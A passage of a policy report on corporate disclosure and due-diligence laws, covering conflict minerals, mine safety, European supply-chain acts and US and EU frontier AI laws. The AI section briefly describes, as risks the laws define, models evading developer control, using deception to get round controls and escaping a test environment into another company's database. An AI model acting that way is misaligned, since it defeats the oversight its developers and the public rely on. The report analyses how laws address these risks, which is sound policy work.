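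|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2010–2019 | 2010–2019 | July 2004–December 2022 |
| Start of the effect | After 2014, when filing began | After 2014 | July 2010, when Congress passed the law |
| Mines | Large industrial mines | Small artisanal mines | Small artisanal mines |
| Comparison | Mining and other regions, inside and outside the ten covered countries | Affected and other territories in the east | Affected and other territories in the east |
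| Result | About 35% fewer conflicts in covered mining regions, relative to other regions | Less conflict where there were more tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, more where there were more gold mines | No overall reduction, and more violence where there were more gold mines |

The starting date makes a large difference. Baik and colleagues treat 2010 to 2014 as the period before the rule took effect, while GAO counts those years as part of the law's impact because the ban and the boycott had already begun. If the early studies are right that violence rose in those years, some of the later improvement could be a recovery from harm the law itself had caused. GAO set aside the 35% result partly for this reason. Baik and colleagues did extend their data back to 2007 as a check, and found that the regions had moved in parallel before the filings began.

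Both dates are defensible, since one isolates what the filings added and the other also captures how companies reacted before they filed. The second is more useful to a lawmaker considering a similar law, because companies will again react before the first report is due.

The choice of mines also matters, because armed groups interfere more with artisanal mines than with industrial ones, which usually have strong security. The industrial data also could not cleanly separate the four minerals in the rule from others such as copper. The 35% figure therefore describes mining regions in general, many of which may have had little to do with the minerals the law covered.

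The comparison group also differs. The Africa-wide result is an average over ten countries, so it could hide a bad outcome in eastern Congo, where most of the armed groups and artisanal mines are. GAO's comparison stays within the east, but armed groups and miners can cross from an affected territory into a neighbouring one, which would make the comparison areas more violent and hide some of the harm.

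The two studies disagree less when both are limited to small mines in eastern Congo. Baik and colleagues calculate that the average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, about 27 in territories that had any, lowered the monthly probability of conflict by 8.2 percentage points. The average number of gold mines, about 63, raised it by 6.3 points. But their calculation also includes a general increase of 10.7 points in all affected territories after 2014, so a territory with 27 tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and no gold mines would have a net increase of about 2.5 points. It would take about 36 such mines to cancel out the general increase, and most mines in eastern Congo are gold mines.

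These are rough sums from rounded estimates, and the general increase may be unrelated to the rule. Still, the sums provide little evidence that disclosure brought peace to eastern Congo. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the rule made tin, tantalum and tungsten mines less attractive to armed groups.

### Why armed groups turned to gold

Gold was the easiest of the four minerals to keep selling. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, and the American rule does not apply to them. Gold is also hard to trace, because miners can easily separate it from its rock and melt it down. Tin, tantalum and tungsten ores leave the mine with other rock attached, which can help identify where they came from.

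Smuggling artisanal gold also saves the cost of exporting it legally, which a non-governmental organisation cited by GAO estimated in 2021 at 12% or 19% of the gold's value, depending on the province. In 2019, UN investigators reported that smugglers took most artisanal gold out of the country, usually bound for Dubai.

Armed groups that lost control of tin or tantalum mines could therefore fight over gold mines instead. A Belgian research institute visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfering at 55% of the gold mines and 35% of the others. Even the lower figure is high, more than ten years after the law. In December 2023, UN investigators reported that checks on tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province.

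It may be unfair to judge a reporting rule by whether it brought peace. Armed groups had sources of money other than minerals. The rebel group M23, for example, collected an average of $27,000 a month at a single border crossing by taxing people who carried goods on foot. Experts told GAO that they would not expect the rule alone to reduce violence much, because the conflict also involves land, ethnic tension, weak government and interference from neighbouring countries.

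The rule does better when judged only by the presence and conduct of armed men around mines. The US State Department reported in 2017 that reforms resulting from the rule had reduced armed groups' presence around tin, tantalum and tungsten sites. A 2020 study found that households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, but did not report feeling safer.

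### Safety records in American mines

The financial reform law that produced the conflict minerals rule also requires listed companies that own American mines to include the mines' safety records in their financial reports. Those records include the citations that government inspectors issue for violations of safety law. The records were already public, but the law put them in front of investors.

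*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that citations and injuries fell at mines whose owners report to the SEC, relative to mines whose owners do not. A 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, put the fall at 11% for citations and 13% for injuries, while a conference version gave about 11% for both. According to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the working paper covered 151 mine owners and measured citations per hour of inspection, so less inspection alone would not explain the fall in citations.

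Labour productivity also fell. This makes the safety result more believable, because safer work is often slower. A company that had only improved its paperwork would have had no reason to produce less.

Investors seem to have supplied the pressure. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, another version of the research, found that when a company disclosed an imminent danger order, its value fell by an average of 0.39%, or $39 million for a company worth $10 billion. Inspectors issue these orders when conditions could kill or seriously injure someone before the mine can fix them.

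Listed companies may differ from private owners in ways that affect safety, and their mines might have improved faster for some other reason. Still, this is the strongest case that disclosure alone changed conduct, because someone other than the company issued the citations and the harm occurred at the company's own site. Better supplier selection therefore cannot explain the fall.

### When disclosure changes conduct

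The mine safety rule gave investors facts that a company could not easily distort, because a citation either exists or does not, and a reader can compare this year's number with last year's. California's law shows that disclosure can work with less clear-cut facts. Its five topics leave room for vague answers, yet a study by She found changes in conduct. The effects were larger where information became more comparable, which suggests that a standard format can make up for some of the vagueness.

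Disclosure also has to reach people who can withhold something from the company. The safety records were already public, but they had more effect once they reached shareholders, who could sell. In California, companies reacted most when campaign groups and socially minded shareholders were already watching them. A gold buyer in Dubai faces no such scrutiny, at least not from people who read SEC filings. Congolese miners and villagers had the most at stake but could not use the filings, and some of them lost work because of how companies responded.

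A long supply chain needs a point where someone can check the facts, and for these four minerals that point is the smelter. A Congolese official put the number of mines producing them at 4,000 to 5,000, and more than 1,000 companies file reports on these minerals. Between the mines and these companies, Baik and colleagues could identify only 301 smelters. A company that cannot inspect thousands of mines can ask whether a smelter has passed an audit, but this check is only as reliable as the audit, and smuggled gold can bypass it altogether.

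The remaining difference is how easily the harm can move. An American mine owner cannot shift a dangerous tunnel to a supplier, although it could sell the mine to a private company that does not have to report. A clothing brand can drop a bad factory, which then looks for other customers. An armed group can leave a tin mine for a gold mine. *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* found some evidence that companies facing the emissions proposal brought production in-house, which counts a supplier's emissions as the company's own but does not necessarily reduce them.

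No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and four or five cases could support other explanations. Even so, harm may move elsewhere, which is a reason to be cautious about good results. Researchers who studied only tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in eastern Congo, for example, could have reported a success and missed the fighting over gold.

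## Did a duty to act achieve more than a duty to report?

Under the laws in France, Germany and Norway, a company cannot comply by admitting that it does nothing. Large companies there are more likely than companies in Britain and Australia to report having a complaint channel for suppliers' workers. German companies disclose abuse far more often than French or Norwegian ones. There is much less evidence that the laws improved anyone's working conditions, and some companies seem to have responded by leaving risky places. The EU and Germany then cut back their laws before researchers could learn much more.

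### What the duty adds

The three laws differ in how far a company must look for harm. A German company's yearly risk analysis must cover its own sites and its direct suppliers. The company must look further along the supply chain only when it has "substantiated knowledge" of abuse there. A chocolate maker that buys cocoa through a trading house could therefore stop at the trading house until it learned of child labour on the farms. Norway refers companies to the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which cover the whole supply chain.

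Complaint channels exist because a company's own search will miss problems that, with a working channel, a seamstress in Bangladesh could report to a buyer in Hamburg. Germany requires a channel that outsiders can use and France requires an alert system, while Norway's act only implies that companies need a channel. German companies must also take remedial action when they find a violation, but German law gives little guidance on what the affected workers should receive.

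### Reports under the two kinds of law

The most direct comparison is Walk Free's *Beyond Compliance*. Walk Free, an international human rights group, worked with the open data platform Wikirate to collect 99 statements made under the French, German and Norwegian laws and 126 made under the British and Australian modern slavery acts. They checked what each statement disclosed about risks, incidents, remedy, complaint channels and prevention.

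The widest gap was in complaint channels. Under the duty-to-act laws, 78% of companies reported a channel open to supply chain workers, compared with 41% under the modern slavery acts. Few companies explained how workers would hear about the channel, and very few published how many people had used it.

Remedy was weaker. Under the duty-to-act laws, 74% of the 99 companies mentioned a remedy process, but only 11% of those, or about eight companies, described one centred on workers, such as compensation. Across both kinds of law, more than 40% of companies claimed to have a remedy process but gave no details of how it worked.

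Companies under the modern slavery acts were slightly more likely to disclose an incident they labelled as forced labour or modern slavery (16%, compared with 12% under the broader laws). A gap that small could be due to chance, but Walk Free also suspects that companies reporting on many rights at once put forced labour under headings such as "social standards".

Walk Free cautions that the two groups are not directly comparable, because the laws and reporting periods differ. The comparison also covers only what companies wrote, so a complaint channel that no worker has heard of counts as much as one that workers use often.

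### Do companies report what the law names?

Walk Free infers from the differences between countries that companies disclose more where the law is precise. *Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure*, an article published by Wielga's organisation, NomoGaia, offers a way to test this. It examines the reports of 30 large companies in each of the same three countries.

| Share of companies that reported | Germany | France | Norway |
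|---|---|---|---|
| An incident of exploitation (Walk Free) | 58% | 26% | 24% |
| Actual harm to human rights (*Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure*) | 50% | 3% | 7% |
| A complaint channel open to supply chain workers (Walk Free) | 97% | 81% | 59% |
| Risks of modern slavery (Walk Free) | 61% | 58% | 78% |

These percentages come from small samples. Walk Free's 58%, for example, is 18 of 31 German companies. But both studies found that German companies were much more likely to disclose harm. The NomoGaia article also found that 23 of the 30 German companies gave the number of complaints they had received, which companies in the other two countries almost never did.

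Norway complicates the inference. Walk Free lists its act as having no explicit duty to disclose incidents, but the act does call for companies to report actual harm they have identified, as well as risks. Only two of the 30 Norwegian companies in the NomoGaia article reported any actual harm, so naming a topic in the law was not enough to get most companies to report on it.

Germany's questionnaire asked companies between 69 and 166 questions, depending on their answers. A company that reported a violation had to state where it happened, what the company did about it and whether that worked. A Norwegian company writing its own account can leave out harm without drawing attention to the omission, whereas a German company has to give an answer that someone could later show to be false. The evidence fits a narrower version of Walk Free's inference, in which companies disclose harm when asked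 about it directly.

Norway's first place on Walk Free's measure of how companies disclose modern slavery risks doesn't contradict this, because a company could score by mentioning the risk in general terms. The NomoGaia article found the German reports more specific about risks.

Direct questions can still get poor answers. When asked on the questionnaire where its staff were at risk from excessive working hours, the shipping company Hapag-Lloyd selected Germany, where it has its headquarters, and explained that it had done so because the risk existed worldwide. Half of the German companies reported no harm anywhere in their operations or supply chains, which is hard to believe of large multinationals.

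The German companies in the NomoGaia article had also reported before they had to. The regulator kept extending the deadline, so the researchers had to use companies that had published early, and those may have been more open to begin with. Walk Free collected its German reports before the final deadline too. This probably explains some of the gap, but the effect would have to be very strong to explain a difference between 50% and 3%, especially as the French companies were also among their country's largest.

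A law that sets a precise minimum can lead companies already above it to do less. India told large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes or explain why they had not. *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026) summarises research which found that companies below the minimum spent more, while those above it cut their spending towards 2%.

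### What companies did differently

France has the oldest of the three laws. *How Due Diligence Shapes Firms' Imports* (Marchal, Abdelsalam and Steglich, 2026) used French administrative data to examine whether companies bought less from places with a high risk of abuse. Companies covered by the law did, but the decline had begun before the law took effect and continued along the same trend. The researchers concluded that the law had no measurable effect on where companies bought.

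Imports are an incomplete test, however. If the law had persuaded companies to stay with bad suppliers and help them improve, as the United Nations recommends, imports would not have changed either.

Other researchers have measured companies' social and environmental performance using ratings sold to investors. In *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs*, Lafarre and Rombouts found that French companies' human rights scores rose after the law, with the largest rises among companies that started with low scores. But Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues found that several social and environmental scores fell at covered companies relative to listed French companies too small for the law to cover, particularly where the law had increased the risk of being sued.

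Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues suggest that companies may have started publishing more honest information, or may have stopped tailoring their policies to rating agencies and focused on avoiding lawsuits. They report that Lafarre and Rombouts attribute their own positive result mostly to better procedures and disclosure. If similar ratings can produce opposite results, they are probably too indirect a measure of working conditions to settle the question.

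The German evidence is about companies that expected a law. In June 2020 a newspaper reported a leaked government plan to cover every company with at least 500 employees in Germany. *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025) uses customs records to compare companies just above that limit with companies just below it. In the six months after the newspaper report, the larger companies cut their average imports of a given product from high-risk sources by up to 23%, mainly by no longer buying the product from a given country at all.

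The records do not identify foreign suppliers, so the researchers had to infer that companies were dropping them. They found no significant change in the average company's overall purchases, although companies audited by one of the four largest accounting firms cut their high-risk imports by about 19%. The final act set the threshold higher than 500 employees, so companies just above 500 had reacted to a duty that never applied to them.

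The smaller companies may have left because they bought so little. Companies with fewer than 1,000 employees bought an average of €375,000 a year from high-risk sources, compared with €22 million for larger companies. A factory has little reason to change its working hours for such a small customer, and the customer may find it cheaper to buy elsewhere than to press for the change.

Norway has the most direct evidence of benefits to workers, though it comes from the companies themselves. For *Evaluering av åpenhetsloven* (2025), the Ministry of Children and Families' evaluation of Norway's Transparency Act, the consultancy KPMG surveyed 600 companies and got 273 replies. Companies reported measures that had improved their supply chains (28%) and their own operations (13%), and KPMG found examples of higher pay and changed terms of employment.

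These figures are probably too high for Norwegian business as a whole. 89% of the largest companies replied, compared with 39% of the smaller ones covered by the act, and KPMG thought that companies familiar with the act might be overrepresented. KPMG also found that in the first two years companies had put much of their work into policies, risk systems and reports, and less into practical measures or remedy. Some had avoided or left high-risk areas instead of trying to fix the problems there. Others complained that being open about problems in their supply chains lowered their scores in public tenders.

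The German reports suggest a similar preference for familiar methods. Of the 30 companies in the NomoGaia article, 27 mentioned audits and 24 mentioned questionnaires in which suppliers assess themselves. Due diligence was supposed to go deeper than either. Modern Slavery PEC concluded in 2024 that the changes fell short of what workers needed, and that companies were passing responsibility down the supply chain without enough support.

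So far, no study of a duty-to-act law has found an improvement in conduct as convincing as the fall in injuries at American mines that followed a reporting rule. This may reflect a difference in the data more than in the laws, because inspectors already count mining injuries, while nobody keeps a comparable record for the suppliers of French or German companies.

### How the EU and Germany cut back their laws

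In February 2025 the European Commission proposed Omnibus I, a package to simplify several sustainability laws. Lawmakers first postponed the due diligence directive, then narrowed it. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the European Parliament approved the final version in December 2025 and it entered into force on 18 March 2026. The table draws on Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* and CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus 1 directive comes into force*, a German government page.

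| | Directive of 2024 | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | More than €450 million in turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | All from July 2029 |
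| Climate transition plans | Required | Dropped |
| EU-wide civil liability | Required | Dropped |

The Norwegian ministry expected even the first version to cover only about 100 of the country's companies, while Norway's own act was expected to cover about 9,000.

The German government weakened the law in practice while parliament was still considering how to change it. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*) that would end companies' duty to report on their due diligence but still require them to document it internally. The change would apply retroactively from January 2023, when the duty began. Later that month the economics ministry told the regulator to pursue only "serious" violations, and in November the online reporting form went out of use, according to Taylor Wessing's *The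 Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026).

The Bundestag debated the bill in January 2026 but had not voted on it by mid-August, ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported. The old act was therefore still in force, and 38 people were checking supply chains in a department meant to have 101 posts. In July the coalition agreed to adopt the EU's narrower rules without additions, which would leave about 150 companies covered, according to van Rinsum. The EU directive has a clause meant to stop countries from weakening existing laws, and campaigners have commissioned a legal opinion on what Germany may do. The details were still undecided on 10 November, when Otten (2026), in *JETZT*, urged readers to write to the justice minister.

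### The arguments over the cuts

The Commission wanted to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive. German business groups made similar arguments but disagreed on how far to go. *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, from the national chambers of commerce (DIHK), presents the bill as easing reporting while leaving the basic duties in place. The Bavarian business association, Vereinigung der Bayerischen Wirtschaft, wanted to abolish the act altogether (*Abschaffung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichten-Änderungsgesetz*, 2025).

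French evidence gives little support to the claim that such laws make companies less competitive. *The French duty of vigilance law* (Reinsberg and Steinert, 2025) studied 11,504 French companies and found no evidence that the law had hurt profitability. A study by Durach and Wang, described in ESCP Business School's *Berlin Research News*, found that costs rose at first, efficiency improved later, and the number of suppliers stayed roughly stable. But the French law covers only very large companies, and the EU has kept its duties for companies of that size, so these studies cannot show what the original directive would have cost a company with 1,200 employees.

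The burden on small suppliers is a stronger argument, since the laws don't cover these companies directly but do cover some of their customers. The Norwegian evaluation found that small companies struggled to meet customers' demands for documentation, and that some buyers passed over suppliers who couldn't meet them, regardless of the actual risk of abuse. Raising the thresholds means fewer customers have to ask for documentation, but a supplier to a very large company may get the same questionnaire as before. Most of the small companies in the evaluation still supported the act.

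Some supporters of the cuts also argue that due diligence laws hurt poor countries by driving buyers away. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, from an employer-funded institute, reports that German goods imports from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, the act's first year. That figure has no comparison group, so it could reflect falling prices or weak demand. The customs study by Koetter and colleagues is better evidence for the same concern, but it found no significant overall effect for the average company.

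Opponents of the German bill object to losing the reports and to what CorA-Netzwerk's *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2026) calls a drastic reduction in sanctions. The research on reporting supports their first objection, because without Germany's questionnaire outsiders would have much less to compare with accounts from workers and journalists. A government worried about paperwork could have shortened the questionnaire and kept the questions about harm.

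### How long such duties last

The EU narrowed its directive before any company had to comply with it. Germany's reporting duty had formally applied for almost three years, but the regulator had promised not to penalise late reports filed by 31 December 2025. The reporting form went out of use eight weeks before that date. The weaker laws in California and Britain have stayed in force for more than a decade.

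Demanding duties may be more likely to be cut back because companies bear the costs early, while evidence of benefits takes years to collect. But the two cutbacks, in Germany and the EU, are weak evidence for this, and they were not independent, since Germany's Christian Democrats also pushed for the EU changes. France has kept its duty since 2017 and Norway since 2022.

The German case also shows that a duty can lose much of its force without a vote in parliament, through extended deadlines, instructions to a regulator and the removal of an online form. If the bill passes, companies that waited will have avoided the cost of a report that others filed on time.

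## How much of frontier AI law rests on developers' own assessments?

Three American states have defined which AI catastrophes their laws cover and left nearly every later judgement to the developer. The EU prescribes a stricter procedure, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. California passed the first of the state laws in 2025, and its government now proposes to set some of the standards itself.

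### Four decisions before a release

Suppose a developer has trained a model with extensive knowledge of chemistry. Before the model is released, somebody has to decide whether chemical weapons are among the risks worth testing for. Somebody also has to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are due. The threshold might be enough help for a chemistry graduate to make a nerve agent they could not have made alone. Somebody then has to judge whether the test results put the model over the threshold. If they do, somebody has to decide whether the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and watching for suspicious users, are good enough to release it anyway.

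A law can give these decisions to different people. With drinking water, for instance, the government usually sets the limit for lead, and the water company tests whether its water meets that limit.

### The promises made in Seoul

The state laws require much of what companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

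In its framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it had chosen them. It would release a model only if it judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, it would not develop or release the model. Outsiders had a small role. The company was to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

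The UK Government announced at the time that governments at the summit had also agreed to develop their own shared risk thresholds, but none of the laws that followed contains one.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

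The legislature decided which risks count. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, such as a wave of ordinary fraud.

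The developer makes the other three decisions. It must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models it uses only internally. SB 53 does not specify where a threshold should lie or forbid the release of a model that crosses one. With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

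SB 53 goes further than a report-only law in one respect, because a large developer is liable to a civil penalty if it doesn't comply with the framework it publishes. Australian companies, by contrast, faced no penalty for breaking the promises in their modern slavery statements.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

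The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break out of a test environment and into another company's database without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt and the developer saw no such increase in risk.

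The developer also decides what to black out in the documents it publishes, and nobody has to approve the redactions first. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

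### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois built their laws on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". All three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, ten topics and grounds for redaction. The table shows the main differences, drawing on the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

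| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened |
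| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the state |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act while still negotiating changes to it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026. The words "in detail" may give officials some grounds to reject a boilerplate framework.

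A bigger difference is that New York will have a dedicated office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can write rules and add reporting requirements. The office could use these powers to ask developers direct questions like those that produced more informative supply chain reports in Germany. It is less clear whether it could set a capability threshold, because its rules must implement the act, which lets developers set their own thresholds.

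*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. The auditor will check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, but the law does not require a sensible threshold. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. This should help people compare developers, but only a little if each company measures danger on its own scale.

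### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is closer to a duty-to-act law. It requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The computing threshold for these duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

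Because the act gives little detail on how to do this, the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the act. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI had expressed support and that Meta had refused to sign.

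The code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, so the code's drafters and each signatory both help decide which risks to assess.

The company must then set its own acceptable level for each risk, in advance and in measurable terms. CSET expects this to stop companies from relaxing their standards just before a release. For each model, the company estimates the risks, compares them with its criteria and adds safeguards until it considers every risk acceptable. Under the code's fourth commitment, reproduced on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, the company itself determines whether the risks are acceptable and decides on that basis whether to go ahead.

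The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) provides one external standard. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company using outdated tests could not defend them just by citing its own framework. However, the leading developers do much to set the state of the art, so the standard will be low wherever they all test badly.

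The public sees less under the code than under the American laws. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Investors and campaigners, whose attention mattered under the supply chain laws, therefore have little to examine, and the code depends more heavily on the regulator.

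### Who makes each decision

| | Which risks count | What level is unacceptable | Whether a model reaches it | Whether the safeguards suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Company, within the category of severe risks | Company, with government input "as appropriate" | Company | Company |
| California | Legislature | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| New York | Legislature | Developer | Developer | Developer |
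| Illinois | Legislature | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| EU code of practice | The code names four, and the company looks for others | Company, in advance and in measurable terms | Company, using state-of-the-art tests | Company |

Officials can challenge some of these decisions afterwards. A state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about its risks. But it would be hard to argue that a developer had set its threshold too high, because the state laws don't specify a level to compare it with.

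Supply chain laws leave less to the company on this point. A German company judges whether its suppliers use forced labour and what to do about it, but it cannot decide how much forced labour is acceptable.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill whose most controversial provisions included one on shutting models down. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), was published in June 2025 and set out the principle of "trust but verify".

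Bommasani and colleagues started from the fact that AI companies have expertise the state needs but are opaque about important parts of their work. They argued that the state should therefore require companies to publish information, and should also create ways to check it that do not depend on the companies' goodwill. They recommended whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. They pointed to consumer products and energy as industries where governments had used companies' expertise but still needed independent checks.

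California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports. Employees who work on critical safety risks can take concerns to the attorney general, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI policies by CSIS, a Washington think tank. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

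SB 53 also gives the state no new power to inspect a model or demand the test results behind a developer's summary, so at least on paper, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice. It presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later.

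Singer and colleagues identify several choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify which companies are covered.

Officials also have to decide how detailed frameworks should be. If they accept general language, they may get boilerplate like that in British companies' modern slavery statements, but a very detailed template could soon be out of date. The state must also decide how to triage information about incidents. Singer and colleagues want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, which will be difficult under such a narrow definition.

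### The case for self-written frameworks

Developers employ many of the people who know how to test their models. Since working on the Carnegie guide, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves support the case for relying on developers' expertise, but they also show how closely the rule-makers and the companies are connected.

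Developers can also respond to new dangers faster than legislators can. A developer can rewrite its framework within weeks, whereas the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

It is also not obvious what a government should write into a fixed standard. Bommasani and colleagues noted that there was still no rigorous science of AI evaluation.

There is also a political argument for modest laws. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A modest law at least produces some information, unlike a stricter bill that is vetoed.

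### The case against

Developers have a commercial interest in judging their own models safe. CSET cited reviews of the industry that found acceptable levels of risk "almost universally undefined". In one review, fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. CSET was writing in July 2025, before any of these laws applied, so its evidence shows what companies did voluntarily.

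Making frameworks binding could encourage companies to promise less. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model with dangerous biological capabilities until two outside laboratories have tested its safeguards, while a rival promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release such a model without outside tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its promise as vague as its rival's.

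The state laws also let developers change their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it, so it could raise a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards. Having to explain may deter some companies from doing this, especially if journalists compare the two versions.

The science of testing AI models is immature, which is a reason not to write today's tests into law, but it also gives developers more room to choose tests that their models will pass. Flexible frameworks can also miss new dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS took the government's response as a sign that models can cross thresholds that voluntary frameworks did not anticipate.

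The argument from expertise is much stronger for some decisions than for others. A developer's chemists may well be the best judges of whether a model helps people make nerve agents and whether its safeguards work, but this does not qualify them to decide how large a chance of mass death the public should accept. A government could set that level and leave the testing to the developer, as governments do with lead in drinking water. But nobody can yet measure a model's risk as reliably as lead in water, so much would still depend on the developer's own estimate.

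### California's change of direction

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed it, but on 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that depart from it.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the proposals. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and have verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor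 without human input.

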